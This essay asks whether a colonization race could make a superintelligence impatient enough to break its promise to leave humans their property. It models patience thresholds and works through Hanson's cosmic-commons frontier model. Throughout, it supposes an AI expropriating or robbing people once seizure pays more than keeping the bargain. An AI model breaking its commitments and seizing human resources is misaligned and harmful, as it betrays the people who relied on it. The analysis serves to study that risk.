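# Burning the cosmic commons: do colonization races make a superintelligence too impatient to keep its bargains with humanity?

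## Bargains, discount rates and unclaimed space

In a colonization race, several parties expand through space and each unoccupied star system goes to whoever reaches it first. Astronomers and economists have modelled interstellar expansion for decades, mostly to guess what alien civilizations might be doing and why nobody has seen them. The models are also relevant to artificial intelligence, because a party that needs resources quickly may be an unreliable partner in a long contract.

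Suppose a superintelligence, an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans, has promised to leave people their property, though it could take that property at any time. It has kept the promise so far because doing so brings benefits every year, such as useful work or the trust of other AIs. Then a race to colonize space begins. The superintelligence can turn material it has now into probes, and a probe that leaves early may reach stars that a rival would otherwise claim. Keeping the bargain will still bring yearly benefits in a thousand years, but by then many of those stars will have owners. The superintelligence must choose between keeping its promise and taking what humans have to use in the race.

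Expropriation here means taking what humans hold or have been promised, whether or not anyone is killed. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, gives an example in *The case for AI property rights*. Private and state wealth in Alaska comes to roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine American states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of every right, and they would win any war that followed. They could then take all of that wealth and leave every Alaskan alive. Taking only part of what humans have also counts as expropriation. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a superintelligence that "taxes" humans by taking part of their output each year and leaving them enough to keep producing.

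### Resources without owners

The cosmic commons is the matter and energy of space that nobody yet owns or controls. The phrase comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he assumes that nobody enforces property rights in an empty "oasis", his word for a place with concentrated resources such as a star system, so the first to land there gets it. This lack of enforced claims to an unoccupied resource is called open access.

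An unregulated fishery is a familiar example on Earth. No skipper owns a fish until it is caught, so a skipper who leaves a young fish to grow mostly leaves it for the next boat. Even if all the skippers would prefer a slower harvest, each does best by fishing hard.

Hanson expects the same among the stars because nothing can travel faster than light. It is hard to see how anyone could police a claim to a distant star against a ship already approaching it at a substantial fraction of light speed. His model assumes this rather than deriving it. He says later work should model property rights and other coordination among colonies.

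A rush for land can also lead a government to break bargains it has already made. In Assadi's telling, the Cherokees held their land under treaties with the American federal government, which lacked the police to keep white settlers out. Andrew Jackson's administration, also motivated by racist ideology, broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this decision did Americans considerable harm because other tribes found it much harder to take American offers seriously, and the Indian Wars grew worse. His accounting is open to dispute, but he describes the relevant kind of choice, in which the government gained land once and suffered the consequences for many years.

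### Why an agent might want resources now

Comparing a lump of resources today with a stream of benefits later requires an effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent trades later resources for resources now, for whatever reason. An agent with a rate of 5% treats 105 units next year as worth 100 today. Quite different facts about the agent and its surroundings can produce the same rate.

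A superintelligence may have a pure time preference, meaning that it cares less about an outcome merely because the outcome is later. For example, someone has this preference if they want cake today rather than tomorrow even though they are certain they would get it tomorrow.

A superintelligence may discount the future because it faces a hazard rate, the chance per year of losing what it expects to receive later. Even if it cares about the next century as much as about today, it will value a promised benefit less if there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the benefit will be permanently cancelled.

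An agent may also discount future resources because the resources it has now can earn a high return. If a tonne of material today can build machinery that yields two tonnes next year, a promise of one tonne next year is worth half a tonne today, even to a perfectly patient agent.

A hazard that threatens only the later payment adds to the discount rate that comes from return and pure time preference, but those two don't add to each other. An agent that can reliably earn 8% on what it holds will discount at 8% or more, however little it minds waiting.

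A race can make an agent hurry entirely through hazard and return, without requiring it to care less about the far future. The hazard is that a rival may take what the agent expected to get later. The return is that having material early lets the agent launch a probe early, which may win stars that a later probe would miss. Hanson's colonists, for example, hurry but have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the moving frontier.

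Thompson argues that a superintelligence should be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It or its owners can keep backups, and nearly all of its existence lies in the future, so it should weigh the future heavily. This seems right, but it removes only the hazard of dying of old age. It leaves the hazard from rivals and the return on an early start unchanged. Thompson's model combines all three in a single discount factor, so his conclusion that a superintelligence will probably be patient enough to tax humans rather than rob them needs the further premise that no race is pushing that factor toward impatience.

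### The patience threshold

Let keeping the bargain bring the superintelligence a benefit $b$ every year for ever, starting next year, and let breaking it bring a gain $G$ once, today. At an effective discount rate $r$, the stream is worth

$$\frac{b}{1+r} + \frac{b}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{b}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{b}{r}.$$

Keeping the bargain is worth more than breaking it when $b/r$ is larger than $G$, or equivalently when $r$ is below $b/G$. The ratio $b/G$ is the patience threshold, the effective discount rate above which breaking the bargain is worth more.

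If $b = 1$ and $G = 20$, the threshold discount rate is 5% a year. An agent that discounts at 2% values the bargain at 50 and keeps it, while one that discounts at 10% values it at only 10 and breaks it to take the 20.

If the 2% agent also faces a 0.000001% chance each year (one in a hundred million) that the bargain collapses, its effective rate rises to 2.000001% and the value of the bargain falls from 50 by about 0.00003. That is too small a change to make breaking the bargain worthwhile. If the yearly hazard is 30%, the effective rate is 32% and the bargain is worth about 3.1, so seizing 20 is much better. (Adding the two rates treats the risk as continuous. If 30% is a flat chance in each year, the bargain is worth about 2.2, and seizing is still much better.) The agent has the same pure time preference in both cases. Knowing that a superintelligence is in a race therefore tells us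 very little about whether it will keep a bargain, unless we also have an estimate of the hazard or the return.

Thompson's condition for taxing rather than stealing is the same inequality in other letters. In his model theft yields $S$ in the first year and only $s$ in each later year, because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Taxation yields $T$ every year. With $\delta$ as the weight on next year's payoff, he finds that taxing wins when $\delta(S-s) \ge S-T$. Put $\delta = 1/(1+r)$ and rearrange, and this becomes

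$$r \le \frac{T-s}{S-T}.$$

The numerator is the benefit of restraint in each later year and the denominator is the immediate gain from theft, so the fraction is again $b/G$.

The threshold also reveals a weakness in the best-known legal version of the argument. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that both humans and AIs gain more from trade than from war. In their illustrative example, a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, so trade overtakes attack after 1,667 rounds. They leave out discounting, saying in a footnote that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds needed.

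That is true only if the discount rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06% a round. At half that rate, trade needs about 2,300 rounds instead of 1,667, which fits the footnote. At 0.1% a round, the present value of all future trade is only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. Salib and Goldstein stress that their figures are schematic, and a round in their model has no fixed length. If the parties trade daily, the threshold is about 24% a year, which leaves room for a lot of impatience, but if a round takes a year, the threshold leaves room for very little.

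The simple formula assumes a constant effective discount rate, but the rate may fall when the race ends. Suppose it is 30% a year during a ten-year race and 0.1% a year afterwards. With $b = 1$, the first ten years of the bargain are worth about 3 and the remaining years about 73, so the bargain is still better than a seizure worth 20. But if the rate settles at 2% after the race, the total is only about 6.7 and the bargain fails. A bargain can therefore survive a short period of impatience if the agent is otherwise extremely patient, and perhaps only then.

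### When a hazard gives no reason to seize

So far we have assumed that the plunder $G$ arrives all at once and cannot be lost afterwards. But real plunder, such as land, mines and factories, often yields its value over years, and an enemy who can cancel the bargain may be able to take it too.

Suppose the seized goods yield 0.4 a year forever. At a 2% discount rate they are worth 20, the same $G$ as before, and the bargain is worth 50. A 30% annual hazard that threatens both equally, such as a rival strong enough to destroy the superintelligence and everything it owns, lowers the value of the bargain to 3.1 and of the seized goods to 1.25. The bargain is still worth two and a half times as much, and raising the hazard further cannot reverse the order, so expecting to lose everything soon gives the superintelligence no reason to seize goods whose benefits arrive slowly.

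Whether a hazard favours seizure therefore depends on when each option yields its benefits and on what the hazard can affect. It favours seizure if the superintelligence can use up the goods before the hazard strikes, or put them beyond its reach, for example by building them into probes that leave beforehand. It also favours seizure if it threatens only the bargain.

Thompson's bleakest case is of this last kind. He imagines many superintelligences, each with only a "tenuous" claim to what humans hold, so each gets one chance to grab it. An AI that leaves human property alone may just be leaving it to the next AI. In his earlier case, where the rivals are equally strong, an AI can take from humans but not from another AI, so goods become safer once an AI has seized them. His remedy is for humans to produce only enough to live on unless the AI pays in advance, since nobody can steal what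 does not yet exist. This requires an AI patient enough to wait for delivery. It also protects only future output, not the existing land, metal and sunlight that a builder of probes would want.

### If the bargain brings in nothing

When $b$ is zero, the patience threshold is also zero. No degree of patience makes keeping the bargain worthwhile, because a yearly benefit of zero adds up to zero even for an agent that does not discount at all. An argument about patience therefore first has to explain where $b$ comes from.

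Courts can't supply $b$. Salib and Goldstein point out that a contract not to attack is unenforceable on this scale, because a successful attacker leaves no functioning court in which to sue. They also argue that promises that only transfer value from one side to the other aren't credible, since the side giving up value always has a motive to stop. They are writing about human promises to AIs, but the argument also applies to a superintelligence that promises to leave humans their property and gets nothing in exchange. Their own source for $b$ is human labour. They expect AIs to keep buying it even after AIs do every task better, as long as humans keep a comparative advantage (meaning that humans give up less by doing some task than AIs would). They accept that this advantage could run out.

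Assadi's source for $b$ remains after human labour ends. He expects AIs to own property and to fear that a system that takes property from idle humans will take theirs next. Filan (2026), who questioned him in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, objected that AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful today expects newer models to overtake it while it still holds savings, so it will not want a rule that strips the useless of their property.

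The answer depends on AI progress continuing, as Filan drew out, on older AIs being no easier to upgrade than humans, and on there being many AIs. Assadi says that a single superintelligence able to kill everyone and rebuild industry by itself would have no instrumental reason to leave humans anything, which is the case $b = 0$.

If $b$ is positive but very small, the threshold is also very small. If human goodwill is worth 0.001 a year and the one-off gain is still 20, the threshold is 0.005% a year. The superintelligence would still keep such a bargain at a hazard of 0.000001%, provided it had almost no other reason to discount, but it would break the bargain at a hazard of 1%.

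## Hanson's model of the colonization frontier

The hazard a race creates and the advantage of an early start both depend on how the racers behave. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* works out how colonists would behave at the outer edge of a very long-running expansion. He assumes that they vary, not that they are greedy or impatient, and asks which of them would still be at the edge after many generations.

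### Explaining an empty sky

Hanson wrote the paper for people who search for alien civilizations, and it does not mention AI. He wanted to explain why the sky looks empty. The universe is so large and old that a civilization could have started spreading long ago, yet none has turned up here. The puzzle remains. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) calculates how often waves of self-spreading probes would have to start to have filled half the cosmos by now. On its most conservative assumptions, with probes flying at a tenth of light speed, one start per billion years among every 1.5 million galaxies would be enough.

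When Hanson was writing, astronomers mostly relied on intuitions about what advanced societies are like. Some thought life fills every available niche, so they expected fast expansion and concluded from the lack of visitors that aliens must be very rare. Others, including Carl Sagan and William Newman, thought aggressive civilizations destroy themselves and leave only peaceful ones with stable populations. These would spread so slowly that the galaxy could be full of them without any having reached Earth. Hanson wanted to replace both intuitions with an economic model, in which colonists choose how to expand and competition determines which choices persist.

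In Hanson's model, the colonists choose the speed and range of their probes, how sturdy to make them, and how long to stay at each star. The later paper *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) instead takes a probe's maximum speed and range as given and calculates how fast the settled region grows.

### What the model assumes

Space in the model is a desert with scattered oases. A seed, meaning a probe that can found a colony, lands at an oasis and builds up an economy from local material. The colony then uses what it has built to launch more seeds, and the cycle repeats farther out.

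Competition shapes the frontier only if colonists differ in what they want, or mutate until they do, and each colony is free to act on its own wishes. The process must also run for many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on fast settlement, points out that Hanson's model allows this because its hops are short. Other civilizations must also be far enough away that the expanding wave doesn't run into theirs first.

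Hanson models a time when technology no longer changes because scientists know the physical laws well and engineers have explored most of the possible designs.

The model also assumes the light-speed limit and open access. In the mailing-list thread *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, Hanson (2000) defended the open-access assumption against people who thought a wise civilization would simply decide not to race. He compared colonists to firms whose price-fixing agreements tend to collapse however clever the firms are. A single colonizing agency could assign claims and take its time. But if some "sooners" got out ahead of it, its police would reach each star after the sooners had left for the next one. Hanson thought a technology for projecting force outward faster than colonists can spread would change this, but he found one hard to imagine.

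To keep the mathematics manageable, the model also assumes that all oases are alike and evenly spread through space, and that each hop is much longer than the distance between neighbouring oases. Colonists share the same technology and care only about average results, not risk. A seed can try to land only once, and it is lost if someone else already holds the oasis.

### How many seeds get through

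Let $R$ be the resources a colony can spend on seeds, after it has paid the fixed cost of a launching facility. Let $C$ be the cost of one more seed, so that the colony launches $R/C$ of them. Let $A$ be the number of seeds it must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight. The expected number of seeds that arrive is then

$$G = \frac{R}{C \cdot A}.$$

For example, a colony with 1,000 units of resources launches 500 seeds if each seed uses 2 units. If one seed in 100 survives, $A$ is 100 and five seeds arrive.

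The colonists' choices affect all three quantities. $R$ rises the longer the colony stays and grows before launching. $A$ rises with the distance the seeds travel, because they break down or hit dust. $C$ depends on how fast the seeds fly and on their hardness, Hanson's word for how well they survive the trip.

$G$ counts all arrivals, including any at oases that already have owners. This makes no difference at the very front of the wave, because almost all the oases ahead are still empty.

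### Why spare growth goes into speed

Let $x$ be the length of a hop and $T$ the time from one landing to the next, which includes both the stay and the flight. A lineage that keeps repeating this cycle advances at an average speed of $x/T$. Hanson's condition for the frontier is that colonists there

$$\text{maximize } \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge 1.$$

A lineage with $G$ below 1 shrinks every generation and dies out. One with $G$ well above 1 can't hold the frontier either, though the reason is less obvious.

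Suppose two seeds from each frontier colony succeed, so the number of colonies doubles with each hop. If one descendant launches slightly earlier or aims slightly farther, and only 1.5 of its seeds succeed, its lineage still grows and also pulls ahead. After enough generations it becomes the frontier, and the slower lineage keeps arriving at stars that are already occupied. A still faster lineage can then overtake the new leaders by giving up more growth. This stops only when $G$ has fallen to 1, meaning that each frontier colony founds one new colony on average, whether it launches a thousand seeds or a trillion.

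This outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson co-wrote, uses a similar selection argument to make it plausible that some alien civilizations expand fast and steadily, and adds that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to this argument. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* also describes colonists sending faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance to be first.

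### An example with numbers

Hanson gives no figures for growth, cost or losses, and in 2000 he was still asking for anyone with an engineering bent to make rough estimates. The numbers below are illustrative and are not his.

Suppose flight destroys seeds at a continuous rate of 10% per light-year, so $A = e^{0.1x}$, and seeds fly at half the speed of light. At launch, the colony is growing at 10% a year and has enough resources for 1,000 seeds at one unit each.

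If one seed in 1,000 survives, then $e^{0.1x} = 1{,}000$, so the hop is $\ln(1{,}000)/0.1$, or about 69 light-years. The flight takes about 138 years.

How long the colony should stay depends on what it would gain by waiting one more year. Its resources would grow by about 10%, and with 10% more seeds it could aim about one light-year farther and still expect one survivor. Flying the extra light-year takes two years, so with the year of waiting it adds three years in total, which is a speed of one third of light speed. If this is faster than the lineage's average speed, waiting raises the average, and if it is slower, waiting lowers it. The colony should therefore launch when the two speeds are equal.

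| Growth over the next year | Extra distance | Extra time (waiting + flying) | Speed of the extra stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 light-years | 1 + 4 years | 0.40 of light speed |
| 10% | 1 light-year | 1 + 2 years | 0.33 of light speed |
| 5% | 0.5 light-years | 1 + 1 years | 0.25 of light speed |

In symbols, let $m$ be the loss rate per light-year, $g$ the growth rate at launch, $v$ the speed of the seeds and $w$ the speed of the frontier. Each extra light-year costs $m/g$ years of waiting and $1/v$ years of flying, so at the best moment to launch

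$$\frac{1}{w} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{m}{g} = 2 + 1 = 3.$$

The frontier thus moves at one third of light speed. The actual time per light-year is $1/v$ plus the ratio of the stay to the hop, so that ratio must equal $m/g$, which is 1 here. The colony stays for about 69 years, and a full generation takes about 207 years.

(A single unit growing at exactly 10% a year would also reach 1,000 in 69 years. But with perfectly steady growth every launch date gives the same frontier speed, so the colony would have no reason to prefer one. A best date exists only if growth was faster earlier on. The colony can still end up at 1,000 after 69 years because it starts slowly, while it brakes and builds a launcher.)

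A more cautious lineage might also stay 69 years and launch 1,000 seeds, but send them only 62 light-years. Two seeds survive, so its numbers double every generation, while the faster lineage only replaces itself. But the cautious lineage's generations last 193 years and it advances at 0.321 of light speed, so after 100,000 years it is about 1,200 light-years behind. As long as the faster lineage has enough members that bad luck doesn't wipe it out, the cautious one will find that others have already reached the best stars.

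A frontier that spreads in all directions needs an average of slightly more than one survivor per colony because its surface keeps growing. At 10,000 light-years from home, a hop of 69 light-years enlarges the surface by about 1.4%, so the average must be about 1.014. This correction hardly matters far from home.

### Faster seeds and tougher seeds

The example fixed the speed of the seeds, but colonists choose this too. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 of light speed shortens the flight by about 12.6 years, which gives the colony that much more time to grow. At 10% a year, its resources would multiply by about 3.5 in that time, so colonists could put up to 3.5 times as many resources into each seed without ending up worse off. The true limit is lower, since growth is already slowing and faster seeds are probably more fragile.

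Making seeds tougher can help even more. If seeds are lost at a constant rate per light-year, making them twice as tough halves that rate and reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. Hanson equates a trillion ordinary seeds with a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

In the example, doubling the hardness cuts the number of seeds needed from 1,000 to about 32, so the colony would be willing to use up to 32 times the resources on each one. If the tougher seeds take only ten times the resources, the colony can launch 100 and expect three survivors. As before, it will use the surplus to reach farther. It can aim 92 light-years away instead of 69 and still expect one survivor, which raises the frontier speed from 0.33 to about 0.36 of light speed even if the stay does not get longer.

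Colonists should keep hardening their seeds until the next improvement costs more than it saves. Hanson says that at this point each extra 1% of hardness raises the cost by at least $A$ percent, where $A$ is the number of seeds launched per survivor. That would be 1,000% in the example. But his equation gives the natural logarithm of $A$, so the correct figure is about 7%, which is still a large premium on hardness.

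### Colonists who fall behind

Luck soon spreads the colonists out. Some seeds land late or fall short, and their descendants find more and more of the oases ahead already occupied. Hanson calls this congestion and measures it by $Q$, the chance that an arriving seed finds its oasis empty. Each colony produces $G \times Q$ new colonies on average. If only half the arriving seeds find an empty oasis, a colony needs two of its seeds to arrive to replace itself.

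Colonists behind the front get those extra arrivals by staying longer at each oasis and launching more seeds. If they can't make the seeds any harder, they also send them more slowly. All this puts them even farther behind, so each generation is on average larger than the last and farther from the front.

They also settle for poorer oases and put more resources into finding out which ones are empty. Suppose that 90% of the oases ahead are occupied. A seed that picks one blindly has a 10% chance of finding it empty. If its sensors show one in a hundred occupied oases as empty, and show every empty oasis correctly, a seed that picks one that looks empty has about a 92% chance of being right.

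The constant loss rate in the example applies only at the very front. Behind it, a seed that faces the same risk of loss every light-year would always do better to fly on toward emptier space than to land in a crowded region. If every seed did that, none would land. Hanson therefore expects seeds to land where their loss rate has begun to rise.

### When to leave home

The same reasoning about waiting implies that frontier colonists launch only once local growth has begun to slow. While a colony's growth rate is still rising, each year of waiting adds more range than the year before, so if waiting was worthwhile last year, it is even more worthwhile this year. If the first colonists behave like their distant descendants, they won't leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows here.

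Growth has mostly sped up so far. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, estimates that the human population doubled every 250,000 years before farming and about every thousand years after it, and that the economy has doubled every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks another jump, to doubling every two weeks, might come within this century. At that rate, waiting a single year would multiply the number of seeds by about 67 million. With the loss rate in the example, this would extend their range by about 180 light-years, so it would make little sense to hurry away.

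Colonists can leave before growth stops, and in the example they leave while it is still 10% a year. The result also depends on the first colonists either already having the preferences that selection would eventually favour or wanting their descendants to keep up with the front. Hanson adds that technological change and risk aversion, which his model leaves out, matter especially at the beginning.

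### What the wildfire burns

Hanson compares colonization to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. In the mailing-list reply *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1999) gives comets as an example. If seeds grow faster in comets than in asteroids, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets, because colonists who stopped to use the asteroids would drop out of the race.

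How slow is too slow? If there is a top speed for seeds and a minimum loss rate in flight, the equation for the frontier's speed also gives a lowest growth rate that colonists anywhere in the wave will tolerate:

$$g_{\min} = \frac{m}{1/w - 1/v}.$$

With the example's numbers, this is 10% a year. Colonists would never build a shell around a star to collect its light if the project returned only 5% a year, however much energy it would eventually yield.

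Hanson uses this model to reconcile past colonization with an apparently empty sky. He was most puzzled by how much matter and energy seems to go unused. In one survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. If big engineering projects are too slow for colonists in a race, a colonization wave could have passed through this part of the galaxy without capturing the starlight. The wave would also have missed a few good oases, and the solar system might be one of them.

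The model guarantees some untouched oases, but perhaps not many. A colony must produce at least one new colony on average, so if no oasis can support more than 1,000 seeds, at least one in 1,000 arriving seeds must find an empty place to land. Colonists could still take 99.9% of the oases if seeds choose blindly, and more if they have good sensors.

Astronomers could look for other traces of colonization. Resources that allow fast growth should be rarer than ordinary physics predicts, and there may be abandoned mines, launchers and crashed seeds. The front itself should still be visible somewhere, perhaps very far away, as a wall of activity.

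A slower wave could also follow and use what the first one left. Hal Finney raised this objection on the mailing list, and Hanson agreed that there might be a third and a fourth wave. In the paper he notes that a second wave from the same origin, moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, would have reached less than half the volume, so most of the space behind the front would still look burnt and empty. But he didn't model the slower waves, so he couldn't say how far behind they would be.

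### Life in the Year Million

The 2008 chapter describes, without equations, how the same frontier might look a million years from now. Its title comes from scrapple, a dish made from the parts of the pig left after the better cuts are taken.

By then the race has gone on for hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson expects frontier colonists to live about as hard a life as most wild animals do, or as most humans did through history when they had barely enough to survive, rather than as "idle gods" with vast powers and time on their hands. They put almost none of the resources they could use for growth or travel into luxuries, and they ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such lives. He says a single mind might be far larger or far smaller than a human one, but he doesn't guess what else their minds are like.

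In 2000 Hanson suggested that selection might simplify the colonists at the frontier. The front of the wave moves through a stable environment of dead matter, so they have little need to adapt to anything clever. Large seeds can carry extra information with little disadvantage, but if seeds are small, selection may remove burdensome features such as "a memory of human desires".

Frontier colonists accept risks that affect one seed at a time, since these average out over a wide front, but they are more wary of dangers that could strike a whole region. Colonists who have fallen a little behind seek risk when choosing their speed. They prefer a gamble between very fast and very slow to a reliable middling speed, because only the very fast speed would return them to the front.

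The pace also depends on what lies ahead. At the edge of a galaxy, where useful oases become scarce, colonists slow down and build up resources for the crossing to the next one. Small galaxies along the way are valuable places to restock.

Colonists in the race may also benefit from some cooperation. Hanson imagines "threads", groups of related colonists who agree on which oases each will target and keep outsiders away. A thread wastes fewer seeds on occupied oases, so threads that work well would gradually take over more of the front.

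Conquest is rare in Hanson's model because he assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to send an invasion across interstellar space. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis, but they wouldn't give the attacker its resources.

### Colonists who stay behind

In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who are hopelessly far behind the front keep chasing it, and any who remain after a launch that has slowed local growth want to leave as soon as possible. Finney objected in 2000 that selection does not act on colonists who can never catch up. Hanson replied that people trapped in a submarine on the seabed try to escape even with no hope of rescue, because their ancestors survived by trying in situations that only looked hopeless. Colonists descended from pioneers might likewise keep racing long after they have lost.

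The 2008 chapter adds colonists who stay behind. A lineage can occasionally divert a tiny fraction of its resources to people who remain at an oasis when the main group leaves, and still stay competitive at the front for a long time. Selection works against this only weakly, so Hanson thinks some lineages probably do it. If a few colonists remain at every occupied oasis, all of those oases soon become well developed, and even if colonists remain at only some of them, their descendants can repopulate the neighbourhood a little later.

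An oasis takes few resources to defend, so whoever stays there first can hold it indefinitely. The character of a region long after the wave has passed would therefore depend on which frontier colonists happened to leave people there and what those people wanted. Hanson calls such preferences "somewhat arbitrary" because they exist despite selection.

Hanson's model was meant to explain why the sky looks empty. In the 1998 paper, the explanation is that almost everyone chases the colonization front. But colonists who stay behind turn the regions it has passed, in Hanson's words, from "dead and empty to lively and full", which again leaves the question of why we see nobody. In 1998 Hanson found it plausible that "squatters" would follow the pioneers, but he had not modelled them. Two years later he pointed out that filling the universe takes variation twice, first to produce colonists who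 leave home and then to produce descendants who stop. He guessed that most of the settlers would come from slower waves. In the 2008 chapter he suggests only that powerful weapons, and oases that hide from them, might explain why the universe still looks untouched.

Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in the Year Million. His analysis applies only if colonists vary enough at the start, pass their character on reliably to their descendants, and compete for enough generations. Fast and varied colonists must also get well away before any central power can coordinate them. While the home system is still growing quickly, it can overrun early deviants with later, better-equipped expeditions, but that becomes harder as its growth slows and the deviants get farther away.

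## Whether frontier haste is impatience

Hanson's frontier colonists use up whatever allows fast growth, launch their seeds and ignore what happens to the oasis afterwards. An agent can hurry because it cares little about the future, as these colonists seem to, or because an opportunity is about to disappear. For example, a traveller running for the last train may have spent years saving for the trip.

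An impatient agent discounts every later benefit of a bargain, whereas an agent that is only hasty discounts the benefits that lose value while it waits and may be perfectly patient about the rest. A superintelligence in a colonization race might therefore keep some bargains and break others.

### Patience that moves with the wave

In Hanson's 1998 model, the value of a new colony is the expected number of daughter colonies it will found, multiplied by the value of each. The model does not discount a daughter colony merely for being founded later. Colonists still want to land early, but only because an early landing leads to more daughter colonies or better-placed ones.

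Far from home, the colonization wave settles into a fixed shape and moves outward at a constant speed $w$. A colony ten light-years behind the front meets the same crowding whether it lands in the year 100,000 or the year 200,000. Its value therefore depends only on where it is relative to the front. If $r$ is its distance from home and $t$ is the time at which it lands, then

$$U(r,t) = U(r - wt).$$

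Two colonies in the same position relative to the front have the same value, even if one comes thousands of years after the other. Colonists therefore have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave (Hanson's Result 7), and they discount only returns that fall behind it. For example, a frontier colonist would give up one colony at the front today for an expected 1.01 colonies at the front in a thousand years.

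### The discount rate at a fixed star

The example from the previous section shows how large this discount is. In it, a frontier colony is growing at 10% a year when it launches its seeds. The seeds fly at half the speed of light and are lost at a rate of 10% per light-year, and the front advances at one third of light speed.

Suppose a seed lands one year late. Its colony can still reach the same stars on time if it launches its own seeds on the original schedule, but it then has one year less to grow. Because the colony is growing by about 10% a year at launch, it launches about 10% fewer seeds.

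If the seed instead lands on time but one light-year farther out, the daughters' flight to the same targets is one light-year shorter, so about 10% more of them survive. The flight also takes two years less, which gives the colony two more years to grow and adds another 20%. A light-year of advance is therefore worth 30%.

(These are continuous rates. A full year's delay lowers the value by 9.5%, and a full light-year of advance raises it by 35%.)

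With $g$ for the growth rate at launch, $m$ for the loss rate per light-year and $v$ for the speed of the seeds, the two rates are

$$-\frac{\partial \ln U}{\partial t} = g = 0.10, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln U}{\partial r} = m + \frac{g}{v} = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.$$

Dividing 0.10 by 0.30 gives one third, which is the speed of the front as a fraction of light speed. The ratio must equal that speed because a colony that lands three years later and one light-year farther out is in the same position relative to the front. The 30% it loses by being late must therefore cancel the 30% it gains by being farther out.

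A colony founded at the front a hundred years from now, about 33 light-years farther out, is worth as much as one founded at the front today. Waiting a hundred years to colonize the star at the front today would reduce that colony's value to about 1/22,000 of what it would be if founded now, if the rate stays at 10%.

Even if the colonists don't mind waiting, the discount is steep because it exactly reflects the expected loss of seeds as they catch up with the front. If a colony stores a seed for a century before sending it, the front has a lead of 33 light-years and is still moving, so the seed must travel 100 light-years over 200 years to catch it. At a loss rate of 10% per light-year, about one seed in 22,000 survives a flight that long.

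Colonists use this rate as a firm uses an interest rate. They reinvest everything while their capital grows faster than 10% a year, and launch when growth falls to 10%. Hanson also lets oases differ in quality and finds that neighbouring colonies all launch at the same growth rate, so growth on a rich oasis takes longer to fall to that rate.

Later generations that have fallen behind the front use a lower rate because they gain less from being slightly closer to it.

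### What real impatience would do to a colonist

Life at the frontier takes a lot of patience. The colony in the example spends all its savings on seeds, almost all of which will be lost, and the one daughter colony it can expect begins 207 years after its own landing.

A colonist with a pure time preference of 5% a year would value a daughter colony that far away at about 1/32,000 of one today. It would therefore prefer to consume some of its resources at home and launch fewer seeds, so its lineage would fall behind those of colonists who don't mind waiting. Selection at the frontier should therefore remove pure time preference rather than create it.

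However, selection acts on what colonists do, whatever their reasons. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson considers colonists with fixed habits, such as launching a set number of years after landing. A lineage with the right habit could stay at the front without having any attitude to the future. Result 7 shows that successful colonists act as if they were patient about returns that keep up, but it doesn't establish whether they have that preference.

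### Why markets favour savers

Economists were studying how selection shapes patience before Hanson applied the idea to space, and his 1998 paper cites two of their studies. One is Blume and Easley's 1992 model of financial markets, which they summarize in a later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Each trader in the model has one rule for how much wealth to save and another for dividing the savings among assets that pay off in different circumstances. The market favours the trader whose share of total wealth grows fastest on average. A trader who saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true probabilities eventually owns all the wealth.

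For example, suppose two traders start with equal wealth and make the same bets, but the first saves 95% of its wealth each period and the second saves 90%. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's grows by about 5.6% each period. After 100 periods, the first trader owns more than 99.5% of their combined wealth.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning traders can't buy and sell claims on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley describe a case in which over-optimistic traders push up the price of assets. Well-informed traders then reasonably choose to consume more and save less, which eventually drives them out of the market.

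The other study, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990), models people rather than traders, in a population that has grown as large as its environment can sustain. Selection favours people who act as if they were maximizing the sum of welfare per head over all current and future generations, with no discount for later ones. They save at the rate that gives the highest consumption every generation can maintain, which economists call the golden rule.

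Even so, these people have a positive discount rate if their population is growing. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the rate in this model matches long-run population growth, although nobody gives later generations less weight. Hansson and Stuart estimate the rate at between zero and a few per cent a year, based on European population growth since 1500. Hanson's frontier also has a discount rate equal to a growth rate and no pure time preference.

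In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) used both studies to argue that our descendants may become very patient, unlike the "impatient optimistic risk-taking young males who dominate science fiction". He thought sexual reproduction favours some discounting of later generations, and that this discounting would fade as minds found other ways to pass on information. The colonists in his 1998 paper behave a little like the young males, but their attitude to returns at the front fits his prediction of patience.

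Patient traders save because they will still own their savings next year, and nobody can take them by getting there first. A frontier colony has the same security at its own oasis, where it saves everything until launch, much as the winning trader would. But it doesn't own the next star, and another colony could get there first, so even a patient colony races.

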